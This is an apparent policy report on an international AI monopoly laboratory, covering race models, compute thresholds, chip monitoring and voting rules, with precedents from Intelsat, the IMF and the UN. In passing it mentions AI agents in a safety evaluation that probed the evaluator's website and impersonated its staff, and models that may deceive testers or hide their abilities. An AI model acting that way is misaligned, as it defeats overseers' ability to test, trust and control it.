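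These two models give conflicting results for a project like Intelsat for AGI. If it merged the Western companies and China responded with a single project of its own, many developers would become two. That is an improvement in the 2026 model but could be the worst outcome in Polborn's. Both models support having a single developer, but a partial merger is risky. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a public project that put safety first could make private competitors more cautious, which would provide some of the benefit without a ban.

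Even a monopolist in these models may accept considerable risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. A monopolist stops when the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk of disaster. Two rivals never stop earlier than that, but they go only a limited amount further if each immediately sees the other stop. In an example where better technology cuts production costs, the monopolist stops at 0.51 on the model's scale and the rivals stop at 0.59 at the latest. In another example, where better technology also wins a larger share of the market, the corresponding points are about 1.9 and 3.5 for one set of values.

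If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, however, both may race until disaster, and they certainly will if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop. Fast and reliable monitoring could therefore provide part of what a monopoly offers. This fits what Dario Amodei said at Davos in January 2026, that he would prefer a slowdown if everyone joined but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

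A companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race if outrunning that research carries little risk, but self-interest leads them to keep pace with the research if the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal AI models for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

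*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, higher shared risk widens the range of conditions in which rational developers deploy AI they expect to do more harm than good, rather than deterring them from racing. The model assumes a very large prize for the winner and little for anyone who follows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the size of the winner's advantage. Governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and self-interest can lead them to pause. The case for removing rivals is therefore strongest if coming first brings lasting dominance. If second place is still worth having, supervised rivals may be able to restrain themselves.

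### Mistakes that one organisation would share

None of these models accounts for an error shared by everyone in an organisation. In an early American hydrogen bomb test, the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as the designers had calculated, because they had treated one ingredient, lithium-7, as nearly inert. Polborn mentions this to show that a precise estimate of risk is of little use when the model behind it is wrong. A single AI laboratory could make a similar error about how its systems learn or what its safety tests measure, and nobody outside the laboratory would have a comparable system to check it on.

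Comparing one developer's work with another's helps only if someone finds the error in time. Suppose a review team has a 70% chance of spotting a serious flaw. Two teams with independent methods would both miss it 9% of the time, but if they had the same blind spots, they would both miss it 30% of the time. If nobody notices the flaw until an AI is out of control, having several developers only adds more chances of a disaster.

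Today's developers may not be very independent. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that AI companies increasingly use similar methods, and that many systems derive from a few large models and may inherit the same faults. In their model, similarity also makes a reckless race more likely, because a firm whose own technology is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so gains more from moving first. Merging near-identical companies would remove less opportunity to check one developer's work against another's than merging companies with different approaches.

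An exclusive laboratory could keep some of this diversity, especially if it were a network of sites, which Hausenloy and colleagues allow for. Separate teams could work from different assumptions and try to break one another's systems. They would need independent budgets and managers, because reviewers whose careers depend on the project going ahead are less likely than competitors to expose its flaws. A treaty could also give outside scientists access to the laboratory's models.

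In the extended race model, a monopoly is safer than rival teams if its chance of making AI safe with full precautions is greater than the rivals' chance multiplied by the safety level they choose. Two fully hostile teams that don't know their own or each other's capability choose a level of one half, so a monopoly would be more dangerous only if the loss of comparison more than halved its chance of success. With enmity at 0.5, the two teams keep full precautions, so any reduction in that chance would make the monopoly more dangerous.

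### Pressure for results and secret rivals

A laboratory without competitors could still have reasons to hurry. Choi and colleagues find that even a monopolist releases AI at the right time for society only if the share of the harm it would pay for equals the share of the benefit it would keep as profit. A company that would pay for a tenth of the harm but keep half the benefit would release too early. Member governments could have a similar bias if they received most of the benefits while the whole world bore the risk. They might also want visible results before an election, or in return for a very large investment.

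The first atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent because it shows that a project can keep its pace after the rival that justified it has gone. The American project was racing against Germany, which was not pursuing a bomb. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, quoted by Polborn, fear of an uncontrollable chain reaction contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue one. The Americans still went ahead with their first test in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. They were still at war with Japan, however, so the case doesn't show how a peacetime laboratory would behave.

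A hidden rival poses the opposite problem. David Wood notes on dw2 that people who are confident they can build safe superintelligence also have to assume that nobody else will build an unsafe one, perhaps first. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, suggests that the most dangerous rival is a very hostile state that is only a little behind, because it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage. The shared risk falls if that state catches up. In the same model, a moderately hostile or much weaker state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

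A state that broke a treaty to build advanced AI in secret would probably be among the more hostile ones. If it were far behind, the laboratory could safely ignore it for a while. If it were close, the world would be back in a two-team race, and the laboratory might not know it was in one. A laboratory that wrongly believed it had a rival might also give up precautions needlessly.

### What time to pause would buy

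The main practical benefit claimed for a monopoly is time, such as the pauses of a few months in MacAskill's plan for Forethought. Those pauses can total no more than the laboratory's lead. If a secret project needed nine months to reach the laboratory's present level, the laboratory could pause for nine months in total, all at once or in parts, before the project caught up. To use that time well, the laboratory would have to know roughly how large its lead was and save most of it for the stage when it mattered. It would also need tests that warned it before a system became dangerous, since a later pause would be too late.

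The work would also have to fit the time available. In three months, researchers might find out why a model had deceived its testers, change its training and check whether the change worked in new situations. They would be unlikely to develop a general theory of how to control superintelligence. MacAskill counts on help from AI systems, but that help would speed up the work only if people could check the results.

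The laboratory would need a rule for ending the pause, preferably written before the pause began. If work resumed on a fixed date whatever the researchers had found, the pause would only postpone the danger. An independent body could set out which results would allow training to resume and which would extend the halt. Chips would accumulate in the meantime, so the laboratory would also have to restart in small steps, without using all the new computing power at once.

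Some pauses are possible without a monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work in 2026 despite having close competitors, and Amodei's proposed law would make every frontier developer wait. A monopoly should therefore be compared with rivals who must all pause together. Its advantage over them is greatest when the necessary pause is longer than rivals would accept or inspectors could enforce.

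### How developers behave when their lead changes

There is little direct evidence that a lead makes developers more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback at the end.

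The experiment did not confirm its main predictions. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis showed that players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. The first effect was robust, but the second was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

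Company records would be better evidence. Investigators could check whether developers test models for longer, give more computing power to safety work and delay launches more often when their lead is large than when it is small. The clearest cases would be surprise releases by a competitor, which shrink a company's lead without changing how safe its own unreleased model is. If companies regularly shortened their tests after such releases and lengthened them when they pulled ahead, the case for removing rivals would be much stronger. If leaders instead used their advantage to move even faster, a monopoly might do the same.

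Companies could also measure the value of outside comparison by testing one another's models before release and recording which serious faults the developer had missed. If testers from different companies kept finding different faults, merging the companies would remove a safeguard. The world would lose little by having a single developer if the testers mostly overlooked the same faults, but someone would still need to find those faults.

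## Can a line be drawn between tools and advanced AI?

Before a company starts a project, it has to know whether the law reserves that work for the international laboratory, and inspectors have to be able to check this. Published plans draw the line by how much computation training uses, by what a system can do in tests, or by how it is designed to work, and several combine these criteria.

### Limits on training compute

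In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. Developers can, however, count training operations in advance. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument than a description, and it has a precedent in arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

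The main limits differ by a factor of a thousand. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposed the same high limit as Forethought, as part of a plan to prevent superintelligence and steer companies towards tools.

| Plan | Limit | Rule above the limit | Released models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC, 2023) | 10^24 FLOP | Only the laboratory may train | Nearly all leading language models since 2022 |
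| Scher and colleagues (MIRI, 2025) | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may train, apart from approved exceptions | The same models, though people could keep using them |
| | 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Nobody may train | Not applicable |
| | 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | Many narrow scientific models as well |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP in total, and 10^20 FLOP per second while running | Nobody may exceed either figure | None with a published estimate |
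| Forethought (2026) | 10^27 FLOP | Training needs the project's approval and checks that the model will not be able to "meaningfully automate" AI research | None with a published estimate |

Hausenloy and colleagues also suggested a lower "Frontier Threshold", above which governments would audit developers, but gave no figure for it.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates the compute behind hundreds of notable models. These are some of its figures:

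| Model | Released | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (protein structures) | May 2024 | 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| ESM3 (protein design) | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-Coder (programming) | July 2025 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
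| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped every model in the table except AlphaFold 3 and gpt-oss-20b. It would also have stopped the leading models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, unless their developers had found a way to train them with a tiny fraction of Grok 4's compute.

It is harder to say which models a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have covered. In 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at half that limit. It also found that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025, so Forethought's limit probably covers some of the newest models. But growth may have slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*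 describes companies investing heavily in more efficient methods, and notes that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

Outsiders can only estimate these figures, because many developers publish too little to calculate them. *Notable AI models* by Our World in Data, based on Epoch AI's data, lists even confident estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three, and speculative ones to within a factor of 31. Another list by Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the figure above. ESM3 is so close to 10^24 FLOP that such an estimate couldn't establish whether it was legal.

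A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by making developers report their own figures. Scher and colleagues would require developers to hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data before any run above 10^22 FLOP. The treaty would also have to define what counts as one operation, because chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. Our World in Data doesn't adjust for this. Scher and colleagues would use the higher of the raw total and its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format.

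### How quickly a limit erodes

A fixed limit becomes less effective as methods improve. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a run that is *R* times smaller can match an earlier one after ln *R* / ln *g* years. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues take from research published in 2024, a 10^24 run matches an earlier 10^27 run after ln 1000 / ln 3, or about 6.3 years. The thousandfold gap between MIRI's limit and Forethought's therefore equals about six years of progress.

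The answer depends heavily on the rate. Aguirre cites a rate of 2.5 times a year for image recognition, which would give 7.5 years. A fivefold rate would give 4.3 years, and a tenfold rate would give three. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. That measure also reflects cheaper chips, so it cannot be used directly in the formula, but it suggests that a threefold rate may be too low for some abilities.

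If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would have become about 32 times as efficient between October 2023, when the MAGIC proposal was published, and December 2026. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would now match one of about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. To hold private developers to the capabilities they could reach in 2023, the consortium would have had to lower its limit from 10^24 to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than Google DeepMind used for AlphaFold 3. The lower limit would have begun to forbid the kind of narrow scientific system that Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to flourish.

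MIRI's draft has a similar problem at the lower end. It lets people own up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could complete a 10^22 FLOP training run in about a week. If training became three times as efficient each year, that run would match today's 10^24 FLOP run after 4.2 years, so people could train models at the forbidden level on unmonitored machines. After about 10.5 years, the same 16 chips could train a model that now takes 10^27 FLOP. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow these efficiency gains. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could also lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need the executive council's approval.

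A limit on training also doesn't restrict the computation a model uses to answer a question, and models released since late 2024 can spend far more time working on a problem. Aguirre's second limit, 10^20 FLOP per second, is meant to address this. It equals the full speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test of abstract reasoning. A competent person might take between 10 and 100 seconds per puzzle, so o3 would need roughly 10^20 FLOP per second to match that speed. The limit would therefore have held o3, an early reasoning model, to about human speed, but later models that need less computation per answer could go much faster.

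### Limits on tested capability

A rule based on tests would not weaken in this way, since a model that could do something forbidden would break the rule however little compute went into it. But developers can't run the tests until they have a model to test. MIRI's draft partly solves this by letting its technical body examine a model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Forethought would have inspectors check that a large training run was not producing an automated AI researcher and, if necessary, have an expert committee decide when someone had built AGI.

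Someone would still have to choose the test and the limit, and a limit on an overall score can forbid the less worrying of two models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. A limit of 165 would have forbidden GPT-6 Astra and allowed Claude Fable 5.1, even though the Claude model was better at software engineering, the skill that matters more for building new AI.

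Tests of real work come closer to measuring what Forethought wants to know. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from the institute's own research. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so by that measure none could replace an AI researcher. But such a model could still do half of a researcher's tasks or double a team's speed. Forethought's draft treaty does not say how much help counts as "meaningful", and a usable rule would need a figure, such as how much faster a research team works with the model than without it.

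Passing such a test would also be weaker evidence than failing it. Testers might not know how to bring out a new model's full abilities, or the model might hide what it could do. A user might also later give it tools that the testers had not tried.

### Aguirre's definition of a tool

Aguirre tries to define the boundary by the kind of system developers build. In *Keep the Future Human*, AGI stands for "autonomous general intelligence", and each word names a property that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

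- *Autonomy* is independence of action, or how much a system does without a person's instructions or oversight.
- *Generality* is the range of tasks it can handle and how well it adapts to new ones.
- *Intelligence* is competence at cognitive tasks.

A full AGI matches or exceeds top human experts in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre argues that the worst dangers come from this combination, which would also let a system replace people altogether. Tool AI can be very capable as long as it lacks this combination and people can reliably control it. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant could be autonomous and general if it was not very intelligent. A system could also be brilliant at nearly everything if it only answered questions.

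The scheme does not say how much of each property is too much, and Aguirre concedes that it is harder to draw firm lines around AGI than around superintelligence. Aguirre would prevent superintelligence by limiting compute. Below those limits, the plan relies on tiers of regulation and on legal liability. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and each company involved could be made to pay the full damages. Developers of systems that lacked one of the properties would face ordinary liability.

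A vague boundary does less damage in a liability law than in a monopoly. A court can decide after an accident whether a system was highly autonomous, and a company unsure of the answer can buy insurance or choose a safer design. Under a monopoly, developers need the answer before they start, because the same project would be legal at the international laboratory and a crime everywhere else. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path*, which would channel frontier development through one international body, but thinks this proposal would take more political will than the liability plan.

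### Three hard cases

Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants as tools, but the same model can suggest one line at a time to a programmer or spend a night writing, running and correcting a program alone. Which it does depends on the software around it and how long people leave it unsupervised, so the developer cannot determine whether it is a tool by inspecting the weights. Such agents also sometimes go beyond their task. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026 agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff.

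A coding agent can also work on the code that trains new AI, which looks much like any other code. A rule against automated AI research would therefore have to govern how companies used the agent, and inspectors would have to watch its work. Compute limits offer little help. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train, hundreds of times less than a limit of 10^27 would allow.

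ESM3, a protein-design model, is narrow and takes no action of its own, so Aguirre's scheme clearly classes it as a tool. MAGIC's limit would probably have forbidden it, although MIRI's technical body could have exempted it as medical technology. Compute has never separated narrow from general AI very well. According to Epoch AI, the first models to pass 10^23 FLOP were two versions of AlphaGo in 2017, which could only play the board game Go. A higher limit avoids the problem for now, because Epoch AI found no biology or game-playing model above 10^25 FLOP.

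But a narrow model can still be dangerous. Someone could use a protein-design model to look for a toxin, even if the model is narrow and uses little compute. Forethought's draft treaty requires the project's own models to be unable to help rogue actors develop or use new biological weapons, but in outside training runs it restricts only the ability to automate AI research. Aguirre's three properties are better for identifying systems that might escape human control than tools that people might misuse.

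A general model could plan experiments, get designs from a protein model, send instructions to an automated laboratory, then read the results and start again. Each part might be a legal tool, but the whole system would have all three of Aguirre's properties. Aguirre recognises that connecting models to one another and to other software can make them dramatically more capable, and would count all the compute behind a result. But adding a protein model the size of ESM3 to a general model the size of Grok 4 raises that total by only about 0.2%. MIRI's draft also leaves part of the problem uncovered, because its definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting.

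These cases suggest using each kind of limit for a different purpose. Compute is useful for deciding which projects inspectors should examine before training begins. Tests and design are better for deciding what to allow, but officials would have to apply them to the whole system as people used it. Many of those decisions would require judgement and have to be repeated whenever users connected a model to something new, so the boundary would depend on an institution as much as on a definition.

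### Watching the chips

Cloud companies would be the first line of enforcement under MAGIC. MIRI's draft instead gives governments 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips) and move it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 such chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. To find smaller ones, each country's police and regulators would have to search sales records and interview technicians, with international inspectors overseeing the work. Watching only the leading developers would not be enough, because most AI compute probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI.

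Chips could do some of the monitoring themselves. Aguirre describes chips that work only with a licence, which covers a set amount of computation, and chips that reveal roughly where they are. A monitoring station sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a determined government, so inspectors would need physical access at first.

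MIRI's draft would require a government that discovered an illegal training run to report and halt it. Nobody would have to prove the developers' intent, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised work above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. If a state refused to stop, other members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means. Forethought would cut the offender off from AI-related trade, but its draft treaty requires a supermajority for enforcement, so a powerful member might escape punishment.

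The time available for any of this would depend on the rival's chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, these chips could complete a 10^24 run in about seven hours and a 10^27 run in about ten months. Inspectors would be unlikely to catch the smaller run in progress, so they would have to find the chips beforehand. But a low limit would make the project illegal from its first day, and other governments would have about five months to stop it before it had used as much compute as Grok 4.

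## Who would control the laboratory?

If inspectors could shut down every rival project, whoever controlled the laboratory would control advanced AI. The member countries would have to decide what to train and on what scale, which values to give the systems, when to release them, and whom to punish or expel for breaking the rules. Badly chosen voting rules could give one country control of a laboratory that the others had helped pay for.

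### Ways to take the decisions

Small countries like giving each state one vote regardless of its size or contribution, but the largest funder usually doesn't. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), when the United States was planning the original Intelsat in 1962, it kept the talks away from the United Nations partly because it expected developing countries to demand equal votes.

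Under weighted voting, as in a company, a member's votes depend on how much money it contributes or how much it uses the laboratory. The country that contributes most is more likely to accept this system, but a member with more than half the votes can make decisions alone unless the treaty requires a supermajority.

A veto lets one member block a decision. Whether vetoes would make the laboratory safer depends on what happens when the members fail to agree. If the laboratory needs approval before it trains each new model, any member with a veto can prevent the training. But if it can carry on until the members vote to stop it, a single member could use its veto to keep a dangerous project running.

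The CIGI plan would use an expert board to judge technical risks, which it could do better than diplomats could. But scientific training doesn't qualify anyone to choose the values of a system that will affect the whole world. Governments would also appoint and pay the experts, so the board's independence would depend on how easily governments could remove them.

### The arithmetic of Intelsat for AGI

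Forethought's plan combines weighted votes with supermajorities. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founding members would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be allocated according to equity, except that companies and individuals would get none.

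The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for "major decisions". These include choosing the company, deciding the AI's values, deploying models, releasing a model's weights, excluding a would-be member, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. A simple majority settles everything else.

The list of major decisions leaves out the budget, the choice of the project's head, and permission for a member to train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project. The list is not exhaustive, but unless the members added that permission to it, the United States could approve its own large training runs, subject to the plan's checks on automated AI research.

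The other members could never outvote the United States, even to punish it for breaking the treaty, because together they would hold at most 48%. They could protect themselves by refusing to support it on major decisions, but how well this protected them would depend on which shares count.

If every shareholder votes, the United States needs another 14.67 percentage points to reach two thirds. The other founders hold 15 percent, so it would need nearly all of their votes if no one else supported it. It could also seek votes from the countries in good standing and those that had bought shares.

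Suppose instead that companies buy the whole 23%. Their shares carry no votes, so only the other 77% count. If the treaty measures majorities against that 77%, the United States, with 52%, has 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%, and can pass major decisions alone. Under the same rule, it could also do so on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, when the founders might be choosing the company and the AI's values.

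It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% would vote. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries can be in good standing without being members. The possibilities are:

| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | Points that vote | American share | Extra points needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52% | 14.67 |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
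| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States could act alone once at least 22 of the 100 points of equity carried no vote. This is an inference from the published shares, not a claim made by Forethought, which describes the two-thirds rule as a meaningful constraint on American power. A treaty could prevent the United States from acting alone by setting the threshold at two thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity.

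The main text of the plan also requires two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The United States would therefore need five partners however the shares were counted, and any four founders could block a decision. New Zealand's consent would count as much as Germany's. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement. If governments signed the appendix as written and companies bought the spare shares, the other founders would have no formal power to stop anything.

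Small members might not sit on the board of governors, which would consist of countries that had supplied more than 1% of the investment. The eight smaller founders would average just under 1.9% each, but one or two could fall below 1% if their shares followed the size of their economies.

### How the original Intelsat diluted American control

The satellite organisation that gave the plan its name also began with an American majority. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to build a global system with other countries. The United States could have built the system alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich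 countries.

Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement. Votes followed each country's estimated use of the system. Comsat held 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each, according to the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall to 50.6% at the lowest. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but that would have allowed it to fall just below half.)

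For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the United States also needed some European support. If the committee failed to agree within sixty days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, which the three non-European allies could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

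This formula avoided the weakness in Forethought's two-thirds rule. It required votes beyond the largest member's own, so the United States always needed partners, however many shares were non-voting.

Comsat's influence went beyond its votes because it also managed the system. It prepared the annual budgets, recommended the type of satellite and selected the contractors, although the committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. Most decisions were unanimous, perhaps because the allies agreed with Comsat or saw no point in opposing it. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, later told the COMSAT History Project that for its first six years the organisation had been "very much a creature of the United States".

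The allies accepted these terms partly because the agreement required members to renegotiate them. The members aimed to have permanent arrangements in force by January 1970. Talks began in 1969, but the new agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late. The interim terms applied until then, so the delay helped the United States.

The new terms capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the United States used, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. A new assembly gave each country one vote, while a board with weighted votes oversaw daily management. Members also gained a procedure for setting up regional systems, which the interim arrangements had not allowed.

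Those systems and, later, fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American government's reason for supporting Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

Forethought treats this history as proof that a dominant country will accept a joint project and let its share of the votes fall. But when the two sides signed the interim agreement, both expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would give the Europeans more bargaining power later. With AI the lead might grow, and Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to give up control. Its plan could also leave the permanent terms until after AGI, when the leading country might need its partners least. The founders would be safer if the first treaty set the later cap and the date it would take effect.

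### Influence without votes at the IMF

An international body is captured when one or a few members have more control over it than its formal rules give them. The best-studied case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and gives its members votes largely according to their contributions.

The IMF's formal rules already favour the United States. Changes to members' contributions require 85% of the votes, and the United States held 16.52% in 2019, so it can block a change alone, as *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) explains. In 2010, IMF members agreed on reforms that would slightly reduce the American share but leave this veto intact. Congress had still not approved them when the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) reviewed them more than four years later.

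A country can use a veto to block a change in the IMF's rules, but not to get a loan approved. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone set out to explain how a country with about 17% of the votes gets the IMF to approve the loans it wants. He used the IMF's archives, interviews with its staff and directors, and statistics on loan conditions, and examined five crises between 1994 and 2001, including those in Mexico, South Korea and Argentina.

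PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, summarises the mechanism in its report on a talk by Stone. Only the IMF's managing director can propose a loan. American officials intervene before the proposal reaches the executive board, and when the board meets, most countries that disagree abstain. About a hundred people attend, which makes confidential bargaining nearly impossible, and many of them have no authority to decide anything. Stone argues that the members have deliberately kept the board ineffective. CEPR, an American think tank, reports just 12 formal votes in 2,000 funding decisions.

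In Stone's theory of the IMF, the formal rules apply in ordinary times, but the leading state, the United States, takes control when it urgently wants an exception for an important country. An AI laboratory would probably be open to similar pressure. If its director decided which models to put forward for release, the host government could press the director long before the members voted.

In *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, Copelovitch and Powers (2021) question how strong the statistical evidence is that a country's closeness to the United States affects its IMF loans. Many studies measure closeness by how a country votes in the UN General Assembly, but they find almost no simple correlation between that measure and the size of loans (−0.07) or the strictness of their conditions (−0.03). When they measure closeness by shared treaties or shared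 membership of international organisations, the results are mixed, and some point the other way. Average closeness to the IMF's five largest shareholders often explains lending just as well as closeness to the United States does.

These findings weaken the claim that the United States controls lending in general. They are less damaging to Stone's theory, since an average over hundreds of loans could hide a few exceptions in major crises. But they also suggest that American influence depends on agreement with the other large shareholders. In Intelsat for AGI, the founders would mostly be close allies with similar interests. Countries outside the group might therefore have as much to fear from the founders acting together as from the United States acting alone.

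Companies can also influence an international body through a member government. In *Lobbying for Conditionality*, Park and Stone compared American lobbying records with IMF loan conditions. When American financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues, IMF programmes tended to contain more conditions on finance, debt and labour markets. When the same firms lobbied more broadly, or lobbied the House of Representatives, the programmes tended to contain fewer. This is a correlation, but an American AI company that held the laboratory's main contract would have strong reasons to lobby in Washington.

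### Buying votes on the Security Council

A rule that requires partners' votes protects the partners only if those votes cannot be bought. The UN Security Council has five permanent members with vetoes and ten rotating members with two-year terms. On the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome, each permanent member has 19.6% of the power and each rotating member has less than 0.2%. By the same index, the United States would have 100% of the power over ordinary decisions in Intelsat for AGI.

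Developing countries receive more aid while they hold a rotating seat on the UN Security Council, even though their votes hardly seem worth buying. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared aid to these countries before, during and after their terms, using records of American aid from 1946 to 2001. While a country served, its American aid rose by an average of 59% and its UN development aid by 8%. According to Global Policy Forum, this meant about $16 million extra from the United States and $1 million from the UN for a typical developing country.

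Kuziemko and Werker found that aid jumped in the year a country was elected and returned to its old level almost as soon as its term ended. Members cannot serve two terms in a row, so they do not choose when to leave. Aid also rose more in years of major diplomatic events, which countries could not have predicted when they sought a seat. This pattern fits vote buying much better than the other explanations they considered, which were that a seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or that a country might win a seat because its standing in the world was already rising. However, the aid data don't show what governments promised one another.

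The increase in UN aid seems to have come mainly through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence. The IMF may serve a similar purpose. *Global horse trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) studied 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the Security Council were more likely to take part in IMF programmes. It also found some evidence that their loans came with fewer conditions. Copelovitch and Powers report that other researchers have found a similar link with World Bank projects.

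*Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) later examined how Security Council members voted from 1960 to 2015. American allies that voted with the United States received more American aid. Less friendly states that did so received IMF loans, perhaps because Washington would rather not be seen paying them directly. Members that voted against the United States received neither reward.

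The laboratory could offer favours more valuable than loans. A dominant member could promise a small founding member early access to a model, a data centre or a lenient ruling on whether it is in good standing. Needing five partners is a stronger safeguard than needing one, but it would fail if five members could easily be won over with such favours. A treaty could make this harder by setting members' benefits in advance and requiring every vote to be published, so that a country would have to explain a sudden change of position to its citizens.

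### The removal of José Bustani

Equal votes among member states did not protect the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites under an international ban. In May 2000, the member states reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, without opposition for a second four-year term. Less than two years later, the United States asked him to resign.

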